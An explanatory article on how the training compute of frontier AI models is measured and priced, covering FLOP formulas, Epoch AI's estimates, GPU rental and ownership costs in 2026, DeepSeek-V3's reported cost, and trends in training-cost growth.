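# Training-compute budgets and whether they can keep growing

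## What a training run uses and how it is measured

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to produce an AI model, normally counting only the final run that produces the released version. It has grown about 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010, according to Our World in Data. For the largest language models, Epoch AI, the research organisation whose database underlies most such counts, estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Few technologies have grown that fast. Epoch AI notes that, at their fastest, mobile phone adoption doubled each year and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year. Much of the growth in compute came from developers spending more, so whether it can continue depends partly on what a training run costs and who can keep paying for it.

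### What happens in a run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. During training, computers feed the model text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, works backwards through the function to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this, batch by batch, over trillions of tokens, using thousands of chips at once for months.

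The loss is the model's average error, and it is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage, called pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the training program reinforces whatever led to good answers. Most people count both stages in training compute, although pretraining loss covers only the first.

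### Why developers wanted larger runs

Loss falls as compute rises, and it falls very regularly. Over a wide range the relation is close to a power law:

loss ∝ compute^(−a)

where a is a small positive number. Suppose a is 0.05, roughly the value that researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measured in 2020. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. A further 11% takes ten times as much again, and halving the loss would take about a millionfold increase. (Later versions of the formula add a floor, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable for any model.) A developer can therefore fit the curve on small, cheap models, read off roughly what a large one should achieve, and commit the money with some confidence. But each further gain of the same size requires the same multiple of a total that is already large. This is why people in the field count compute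 in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten.

Although each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by only 11%, several such increases together have greatly improved what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) produced rudimentary text, while its GPT-4 (2023), trained with about 10,000 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates, could work through difficult problems. Not all of the improvement came from compute. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) divides the causes of progress into compute and "know-how", meaning better ways to design and train models, and argues that outsiders cannot currently tell how much each contributed.

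Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the following February to general disappointment, seemed to confirm this. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this largely to market pressure, since scaling up the newer post-training methods would have taken more time, and expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. That forecast proved correct when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its largest training project to date, in September 2026.

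### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition or a multiplication) on decimal numbers. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second. The usual yardstick is the H100, a graphics processor, or GPU, that Nvidia designed for AI work, with a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second when it handles numbers in a 16-bit format. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, which is one chip for one hour. No run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout, because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and some of them fail. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Together these give the hardware formula:

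compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A training run on 1,000 H100s for two months at 30% utilisation performs about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses about 1.4 million chip-hours. Each H100 can perform slightly under 10^15 operations per second, and two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is slightly under 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 million.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, according to Epoch AI. At peak speed those chips could have done about 10^26 FLOP in that time, which implies utilisation of about 40%. A single H100 working at the same rate would have needed more than 3,000 years.

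A second route to the total ignores the hardware and counts what the training procedure requires. The counting formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find the corrections takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by 6 gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, in line with the figure above. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count. A developer can also trade parameters against tokens while keeping the same total, and some splits give a much better model than others.

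When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Under either method, the amount of work a FLOP represents depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who changes format can double the count on the same chips. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for this, but a factor of two is tolerable when the estimates themselves can be off by a factor of ten.

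The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit for measuring a whole fleet of chips. It expresses each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed, so a developer's total can include several generations of Nvidia chips and perhaps Google's or Amazon's as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. By the end of 2025, roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide, though not all were in operation yet. These figures compare peak speeds, which may differ from the speeds chips achieve in real work.

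### The largest runs in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra has the highest training-compute estimate of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP according to Our World in Data. That is nearly 50 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. The largest known training run before Astra was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI has not published a compute figure for Astra, but the estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations can be roughly checked against a remark by Aidan Clark, a vice-president for research at OpenAI. He said before the release that pretraining had used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would have taken about nine months to perform that many operations. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, made up most of OpenAI's computing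 power by the end of 2025. It is a little over twice as fast at 16-bit precision, which would cut the time to about four months. The estimate is therefore plausible but not precise, because Clark gave neither the type of chip nor the length of the run.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much it knows, and Our World in Data reproduces the grades:

| Grade | Typical evidence | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
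| Confident | The developer states the chips and the time, for example 30,000 H100s for 45 days | within a factor of 3 |
| Likely | A detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, the size of a data centre | within a factor of 10 |
| Speculative | The compute of other models with similar abilities | within a factor of 31 |

Clark's remark seems to count as "likely" evidence, so the true figure for Astra could be anywhere from about 9 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^27.

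The speculative estimates also assume that better models used more compute. In its search for models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI found that some developers had disclosed too little, so it inferred the compute of language models from benchmark scores and that of image and video models from other measures of quality, such as users' preferences. This is reasonable for a rough estimate of size, but it overestimates the compute used by a developer with unusually good methods. The estimates also can't be used to work out how much progress came from compute, because they already assume a relationship between compute and quality.

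When Anthropic published its loss curve in December 2026, it said that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) highlighted the statement and a clarification that the ceiling includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the claim covers most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, so the largest may well exceed the ceiling. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations at 8-bit precision, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and now halved the guess to 25,000 H100s' worth. If Anthropic's ceiling is right, some models at or near the frontier of ability took at most about a ninth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Astra.

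Outsiders usually have little information about how much compute a developer used to train a model. Of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, about half have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data. Ritchie found no leading model whose developer had reported its compute directly, and hardly any from the past year for which Epoch AI had even a rough estimate. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. "Largest known run" therefore means the largest that someone has been able to estimate. The trend of four- to fivefold annual growth is also less certain after early 2025, because Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models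 since then.

### Experiments and inference

Before a final run, researchers do many experiments. They train small models to compare designs and data mixtures, fit scaling curves to the results, and abandon many attempts. The released model's training compute excludes all of this work. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop when experiments are included. After release, inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks, uses the same kinds of chip.

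By the hardware formula, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at 40% utilisation, could have performed Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations in about 16 days. No company could put all its chips onto one run, which is partly why final runs take months, but the comparison suggests that even a record-breaking run uses a modest part of a large developer's yearly computing capacity. Bigger data centres make room for experiments as well as bigger final runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest single site in December 2025 could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

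### From dollars to FLOP

Compute also has a price, and the budget formula expresses the same total in money:

compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

At 30% utilisation, an H100 performs about 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Dividing that by the hourly rent gives the number of FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI uses this figure to convert the FLOP of final training runs into dollars and compare them with companies' total spending on research computing.

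Compute grows only as fast as spending multiplied by what a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, growing compute fourfold in a year requires spending to grow by 4 ÷ 1.3, or about threefold. Five years of such growth would multiply spending by roughly 275. Developers can get more compute per dollar by moving to 8-bit numbers or raising utilisation, but the change of format roughly doubles the speed only once, and utilisation cannot pass 100%. They can also shift money from experiments to the final run, but only until the experiment budget runs out. Once these options are exhausted, most of a fourfold rise has to come from spending at recent rates of hardware improvement.

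## What a training run costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two estimates of what it cost to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The lower one, about $40 million, adds the value the hardware lost during the final run to the cost of the electricity. The higher one, about $800 million, is the cost of buying all that hardware. The higher figure is the relevant one for whether a start-up could afford such a run, and the lower for how much of OpenAI's resources the run used up.

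Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University studied 41 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. They counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Developers seldom publish costs, so outsiders calculate most of the figures by multiplying chip-hours by a price per chip-hour. Much of the disagreement about training costs is over which price to use.

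### Pricing a run at cloud rates

The simplest method is to suppose that the developer rented every chip:

cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Chip-hours come from the developer's disclosures or from dividing the training compute by the speed the chips achieved. The price is harder to determine because rental rates for the same chip vary between companies and over time. Cottier and colleagues collected 142 price records for 24 kinds of chip, made up of 90 rental rates and 52 purchase prices. For each model, they looked for a rate for the right chip from the cloud company the developer had most likely used, such as Google Cloud for Google's laboratories and Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI. They estimated when the developer had obtained the chips by subtracting the training time and two months of preparation from the publication date, then used the price nearest that date. If no record matched,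 they used the price of a similar chip or a price from a more distant date.

They also had to choose between rates for different lengths of commitment, and used the three-year rate even though most runs lasted weeks or months. When they asked cloud companies for custom quotes, the offers were sometimes far below the public prices, and the three-year rate seemed closest on average to what a developer would pay.

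Perhaps the best-known training cost comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), which multiplied the model's chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
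| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With 2,048 chips, this much work takes about 57 days. The reported chip-hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the counting formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for pretraining. Doing this in 2.664 million chip-hours requires about 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, which is an ordinary utilisation. DeepSeek's training system also supported faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the claim doesn't require exceptional efficiency. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10% below the reported total, and priced them at $2.9 million. Most of the difference in cost comes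 from the assumed price, which was less than $1.20 an hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2.

DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component and retrain the model to see the effect. The sum also excludes salaries and data. In post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in its R1 series, and 5,000 chip-hours can hardly have covered training that model as well. DeepSeek ran the training on its own cluster, so the $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price rather than an amount it paid. The total is a fair estimate of what another developer who already had the finished recipe would have paid to rent the chips for one successful run.

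Some published figures cover even less. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. That figure covers only the reinforcement learning stage, which used 512 H800s for three weeks at slightly more than $2 per GPU-hour. It excludes the cost of the existing model MiniMax started from and of continuing that model's pretraining on a further 7.5 trillion tokens.

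### What an hour costs in 2026

Cloud companies sell the same chip-hour on different terms. The list price, or on-demand price, is the rate for a customer who makes no commitment. Reserved capacity usually costs less per hour, but the customer has to pay for months or years of it. Spot capacity is whatever the provider has left over. It is normally the cheapest, but the provider can take it back at short notice, so it suits small jobs better than a run that needs thousands of chips together for months. Large customers negotiate their own rates.

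List prices are a poor guide to what those customers pay. Most of the rental market consists of contracts of six months or longer at privately negotiated rates, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that also helps arrange rentals. Providers tend not to change their on-demand prices until nearly all their chips are rented or too many are idle, so list prices stay flat for a long time and then jump, often after contract prices have already moved.

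Rental prices vary widely even for one chip, the H100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Azure. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity that customers prepay in blocks. Nebius, a smaller cloud company, raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, as the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Two weeks later, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two series draw on different data, so the gap between them does not exactly measure the usual discount.

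| H100 price per hour | Kind of price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | One-year contract | October 2025 |
| $2.35 | One-year contract | March 2026 |
| $1.49 | Cheapest marketplace rate | October 2026 |
| $2.74 | Index of completed rentals | October 2026 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised on-demand rate | October 2026 |
| $4.50 | Nebius list price | October 2026 |
| $5.97 | Amazon prepaid block | October 2026 |
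| $6.98 | Azure | October 2026 |

SemiAnalysis gets its contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. These prices rose by almost 40% in five months. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% in 2026 as of May, and thought the most likely cause was that Anthropic and OpenAI were both renting far more chips. SemiAnalysis also pointed to image and video generation, and to expensive memory chips, which raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay or abandon plans for them. By March, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot capacity on Amazon's B200s, a newer Nvidia chip.

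On September 7 the trading platform Ornn put the H100's rental price at $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier, Jeong (정) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). By late November there were signs of a glut and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that prices for GPU rental and for AI tokens moved in opposite directions over the year. The price of a model's output is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the chips behind it.

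For renters, a 30% rise in price cancels about a year of hardware improvement. At 30% utilisation, a dollar of H100 rental bought about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP at the October 2025 contract price and about 4.3 × 10^17 at the March 2026 price. The choice of price date can also greatly change the estimated cost of a past run, which is why Cottier and colleagues matched prices to dates. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million H200-hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss public model, but gives no price for either. At $2 an hour, the runs would have cost $4.2 million and $12 million. At Ornn's September 2026 rates ($3.28 for the H100 and $4.56 for the H200), they would cost $6.9 million and $27 million.

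OpenAI paid roughly $2 or a little less for each hour of an H100-equivalent in 2025, which is close to the contract price and far below most list prices. This estimate uses media reports that it spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, and assumes an average capacity of around a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 400,000 to about 1.7 million during the year. But a large customer in a hurry may get no discount. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, the rate would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Including the part of Colossus 2 lowers the rate by an unknown amount, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

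### Pricing a run as the owner

Developers that own their chips still have them when a training run ends, so charging the full purchase price to one run would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues instead charged each run only for the value the chips lost during it. They calculated this amortised cost in stages.

They began with the price of an installed chip. A GPU has to sit in a server with memory, ordinary processors and fast links to its neighbours, and a network has to join the servers together. Comparing the prices of Nvidia's eight-chip servers with those of single cards, for three generations of chip, they found that the server multiplies the price of the chip by about 1.64. The network is about 19% of the cost of a cluster, which multiplies it by a further 1.23:

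installed cost = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The value then falls with age, because newer chips offer more computing for the same money. The study used the rate at which the price-performance of GPUs had been improving, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

value at start of run = installed cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

An installed chip is therefore worth 72% of its original cost after one year, 52% after two and 38% after three. To find the loss during a run, the study multiplied the starting value by the fraction of a year that the run took and by the yearly rate of loss, which is 0.14 × ln 10, or 0.322:

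amortised cost ≈ value at start of run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

(There are 8,760 hours in a year. Using chip-hours avoids having to know the number of chips and the length of the run separately, and the approximation is good for runs of a few months.)

Suppose an H100 costs $30,000, the middle of the range that the GPU rental company Spheron gave in *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from listings in July. For a new chip without its server or network, the formula gives 30,000 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760, or about $1.10 an hour. Including the server and network roughly doubles the price, to about $60,500, and the hourly cost, to about $2.23.

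Electricity adds little. The study's formula is:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of rated power drawn × overhead × chip-hours

Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. GPUs draw about 75% of their rated power during training, and cooling and power distribution add another 10% in the data centres of the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Epoch AI uses as a typical industrial price at American data-centre sites, an H100 uses 9 or 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour.

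The $1.10 an hour covers only the bare chip, while the $2.74 that customers were paying in October 2026 also covered the server, the network and the electricity. With those included, a new H100 costs its owner about $2.32 an hour, which is 15% below the October 2026 price and well above the $1.70 that customers paid a year earlier. Cloud companies were not necessarily losing money at $1.70, because a chip loses the most value in its first year, so older chips cost less per hour to own. Over four years, the same depreciation curve gives an average of $1.25 an hour before electricity. By October 2025 the first H100s were almost three years old, and at that age the formula puts the cost at about $1 an hour, including electricity.

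Google's chips are harder to price because Google had never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each one cost the company. For the TPU v4, its 2021 design, they took a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 as the low end and the price of an equivalent GPU, about $12,100, as the high end. The geometric mean of the two is about $5,200. This low figure partly explains why the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is $30 million, less than GPT-4's $40 million. The study's 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate for TPU runs and from 0.3 to 4 times for GPU runs, which puts GPT-4 between $12 million and $160 million.

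H100s have held their value better than the study assumed. Its formula implies that an H100 from the first shipments would keep only about 30% of its value by September 2026. But Spheron found cards still on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, and SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before. Ornn said a normal depreciation model would have shown the chip losing value while customers were paying more for it. A year earlier, the investor Michael Burry had argued the opposite, that big technology companies were writing off their chips too slowly and so inflating their profits.

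If chips hold their value, a run uses up less of the owner's wealth than the formula implies. But the owner also gives up more rent by using the chips instead of renting them out, and in a shortage the lost rent may be the better measure of the run's cost. The formula is less sensitive to the rate at which chips lose value than one might expect, because a faster decline means that a run uses up a larger share of the chips' value but also that the chips are worth less when the run starts. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.14 to 0.10, their estimates fell by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%.

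### Why cloud prices gave higher costs and the same trend

On average, Cottier and colleagues' estimates of training costs were about twice as high for rented cloud hardware as for owned hardware. Rent has to cover the building, staff, idle time and the provider's profit, as well as the hardware and electricity. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), their summary of the study, they argue that cloud prices overstate the cost of many frontier models because the developers often own their hardware or have private agreements with a cloud company.

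The owner's method probably errs in the other direction. It leaves out the data-centre building and its upkeep, as well as interest on the money that bought the chips. The study could check its estimates against a known cost for only two models, both from 2022:

| Model | Cloud estimate | Owner's estimate | Cost from developer's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million | about $1.2 million |
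| OPT-175B | $1.5 million | $0.7 million | about $2.0 million |

An open research collaboration developed BLOOM, and the $1.2 million cost of its final run is itself an estimate. That run used 37% of the project's energy, so the study assigned it 37% of a €3 million budget. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the study multiplied 793.5 hours by a rate of $2,500 an hour from the training logbook. The true cost was between the two estimates for BLOOM and above both for OPT. Two models are a small sample, but they give no reason to think that the owner's method is more accurate for a single run. The study still recommends that method for frontier models, reasoning that large developers pay less than the public rates.

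The better method now depends on the developer. According to Epoch AI, Google and Meta mostly own their chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Multiplying a negotiated contract price by chip-hours gives a figure close to what OpenAI and Anthropic pay.

The two methods gave different costs but nearly the same growth, 2.4-fold a year for owners and 2.5-fold at cloud prices. If one estimate is always about twice the other, both grow at about the same rate. The agreement shows only that the trend doesn't depend much on how one prices a chip-hour. Both methods multiply a price by the same number of chip-hours, so an error in that number would distort both trends equally.

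### What it takes to buy the hardware

A training run uses up only three months of a chip's life, but the developer needs the whole cluster at once, and somebody has to pay for it in advance. This acquisition cost is usually between ten and a hundred times the amortised cost.

GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to acquire, 20 times the estimated $40 million cost of the training run. OpenAI reportedly used Nvidia's A100, which came out in May 2020, and finished training the model in August 2022. If the run lasted three months, the chips had been available for about a year and three quarters when it began and, by the formulas, had kept 57% of their value. The run used up about 8% of that remaining value. Multiplying $800 million by 0.57 and 0.08 gives about $37 million, and electricity makes up most of the difference from $40 million. The other $760 million or so was either value the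 chips had lost before the run began or value they still had when it ended. Acquisition costs are also more certain than the costs of the run, with a 90% interval from half to twice the estimate for GPUs.

These figures cover only the chips, servers and network. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the cost of a complete data centre, using a model Epoch published in May 2026. In that model, a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The calculation is for a hypothetical site where every server is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

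To add the two kinds of cost together, Epoch AI turns the up-front spending into a yearly charge that covers wear and a return on the capital. The charge is 24% of the price for servers and networks and 13% for buildings, which last longer. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, and servers make up 60% of it. Working back from these figures splits the $38 billion into about $24 billion for servers and networks and about $14 billion for the building, the power equipment and everything else. Electricity comes to about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, assuming the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average.

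The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the servers last. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. The disputed question of how fast old chips lose value therefore matters at least as much here as any detail of construction. A separate Epoch AI estimate, for its database of real sites, is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and the same $14 billion for everything else.

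SemiAnalysis estimates that 100 megawatts can power about 48,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips, which suggests around 480,000 in a gigawatt. At $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt, each chip costs its owner roughly $2 an hour, including the building, staff and capital. A single B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026, according to Ornn. Long contracts are cheaper, but a company that can raise $38 billion and keep its chips busy evidently gets its computing for much less than one that rents by the hour.

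### Counting experiments and staff

All of these methods estimate the cost of the final run or the hardware for it. For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of developing the model, from the first experiments to publication.

They scaled up the compute of the final run to allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The evidence for how much to add was thin and varied:

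- The smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI described used at least 14% as much compute as the main run.
- Smaller models took about 63% of the compute for BLOOM, which makes the total 2.7 times the final run.
- OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- An estimate for Meta's AI systems as a whole had one unit of experimentation for every two of training.

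The researchers used this evidence to choose a range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. All of it dates from 2022 or earlier, when laboratories had far fewer chips for research than they have now.

The estimate of staff costs is the number of contributors on each paper multiplied by the share of working time each probably gave to the model, the length of the project and typical pay. The share of working time was the weakest input, with a range of 5% to 80% of a full-time job for most contributors and a median of 20%. Yearly pay had a median of $330,000, including company shares, taxes and benefits.

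Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost, research staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. If company shares are left out of staff pay, the staff portion falls to 19–33%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff portion, at 49%, partly because Google's own chips made the hardware cheap and partly because its paper names 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little work on the model.

GPT-4's amortised hardware cost rises to $90 million when the whole development is counted. Hardware was 47–64% of the total for these models, so the whole project probably cost around $140 million to $190 million, excluding data and the data-centre buildings. Cottier and colleagues warn against applying their staff percentages to later models, and the market for researchers has changed since. Epoch AI notes that Meta offered enormous pay packages to recruit researchers in 2025.

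### One run, several prices

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient run for comparing the methods because its developer published both the number of chips and the chip-hours. The owner's figures below assume that an H800 cost $30,000, the same as an H100, and had been available for a year when training began. They also assume the 25% energy overhead and an electricity price of 8.34 cents. The development figure is the least certain because it applies the American companies' ratios for experiments and staff, which may not suit a Chinese company.

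| Method | Calculation | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, DeepSeek's assumed rent | 2.788 million hours × $2 | $5.6 million | What would it have cost to rent the chips for this run? |
| Cloud, index of completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.788 million hours × $2.74 | $7.6 million | What would it cost to repeat the run on rented H100s? |
| Cloud, Azure rate, October 2026 | 2.788 million hours × $6.98 | $19 million | What would a customer with no discount pay to repeat it? |
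| Amortised | 2.788 million hours × about $1.71, including electricity | $4.8 million | How much of the owner's resources did the run use up? |
| Acquisition | 2,048 chips × $60,500 | $124 million | How much money must someone raise to own the cluster? |
| Whole development | Amortised cost × 2.2, plus staff at 29–49% of the total | $15–21 million (about $8–37 million with factors of 1.2 to 4) | What did it cost to create the model, including experiments and researchers? |

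## How fast the cost has grown, and forecasts that it would become unaffordable

The cost of training the largest AI models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Cottier and colleagues. At that rate it doubles roughly every nine months and rises 80-fold in five years. A year earlier, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier had estimated growth of 3.1-fold a year across all the systems he studied and 1.6-fold for the largest ones. A ten-year projection multiplies the cost by about 100 at the lower of these two rates and by about 80,000 at the higher.

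### Why the measured rates differ

The 2023 study covered 124 machine learning systems published between 2009 and 2022. Developers had often not reported how many chips they used or for how long, so Cottier worked from training compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (FLOP per second per dollar × utilisation × working life)

The part in brackets is the number of operations that a dollar of hardware performs before its owner replaces it. Cottier assumed 35% utilisation and a working life of two years for every system. He took the speed per dollar at each system's publication date from the general trend across 470 GPUs, which doubled about every 2.5 years. By this method, an H100 bought for $30,000 would perform about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, fairly close to the 5.9 × 10^17 that a dollar of rental bought in October 2025.

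For 48 systems trained on known Nvidia chips, he repeated the calculation with the actual chip's price and speed. The resulting costs were about twice as high but grew at much the same rate in a like-for-like comparison. His headline rate, 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, is a weighted mixture of the two results. The table shows this and the other rates as yearly multiples.

| Study and sample | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
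|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all systems, 2009–2022 | 124 | 3.1-fold | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| 2023, large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 25 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| 2024, amortised cost | 41 | 2.4-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| 2024, amortised cost without Google's TPUs | 22 | 3.0-fold | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| 2024, cloud prices | 36 | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| 2024, purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 3.0 |

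The 2.4-fold rate falls just inside both 2023 intervals, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. All of these rates are slopes of lines fitted to widely scattered points. In the 2024 study, time accounts for 58% of the variation in amortised cost (on a logarithmic scale), and an individual model's cost can be several times above or below the line.

The low rate for large systems seems to come mostly from where that series starts. Cottier counted a system as large-scale if it used far more compute than was normal at the time. Two of the early ones, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, used so much compute that later outliers look modest by comparison. Starting from AlphaGo Zero also gives a low rate with more recent data. It took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 in 2026. That is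 growth of about 2.6-fold a year, although compute for the largest language models grew four- to fivefold a year.

Cottier pointed out that training costs for large systems could not keep growing so much more slowly than costs for all systems, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones. By the start of 2030, his fitted lines had an average notable system costing $500 million and a large-scale one $80 million. He still thought the evidence was strong enough to conclude that spending on the largest runs was growing more slowly than spending on notable systems as a whole.

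The 2024 study used its top-ten rule instead and covered models through the end of 2023, so it included GPT-4 at $40 million and Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The most expensive system in the 2023 study was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. Part of the increase arises because the earlier study counted only the cost of the chips, and including servers and networking roughly doubles the cost. But most of the increase is real, and expensive models at the end of a series make the fitted line steeper.

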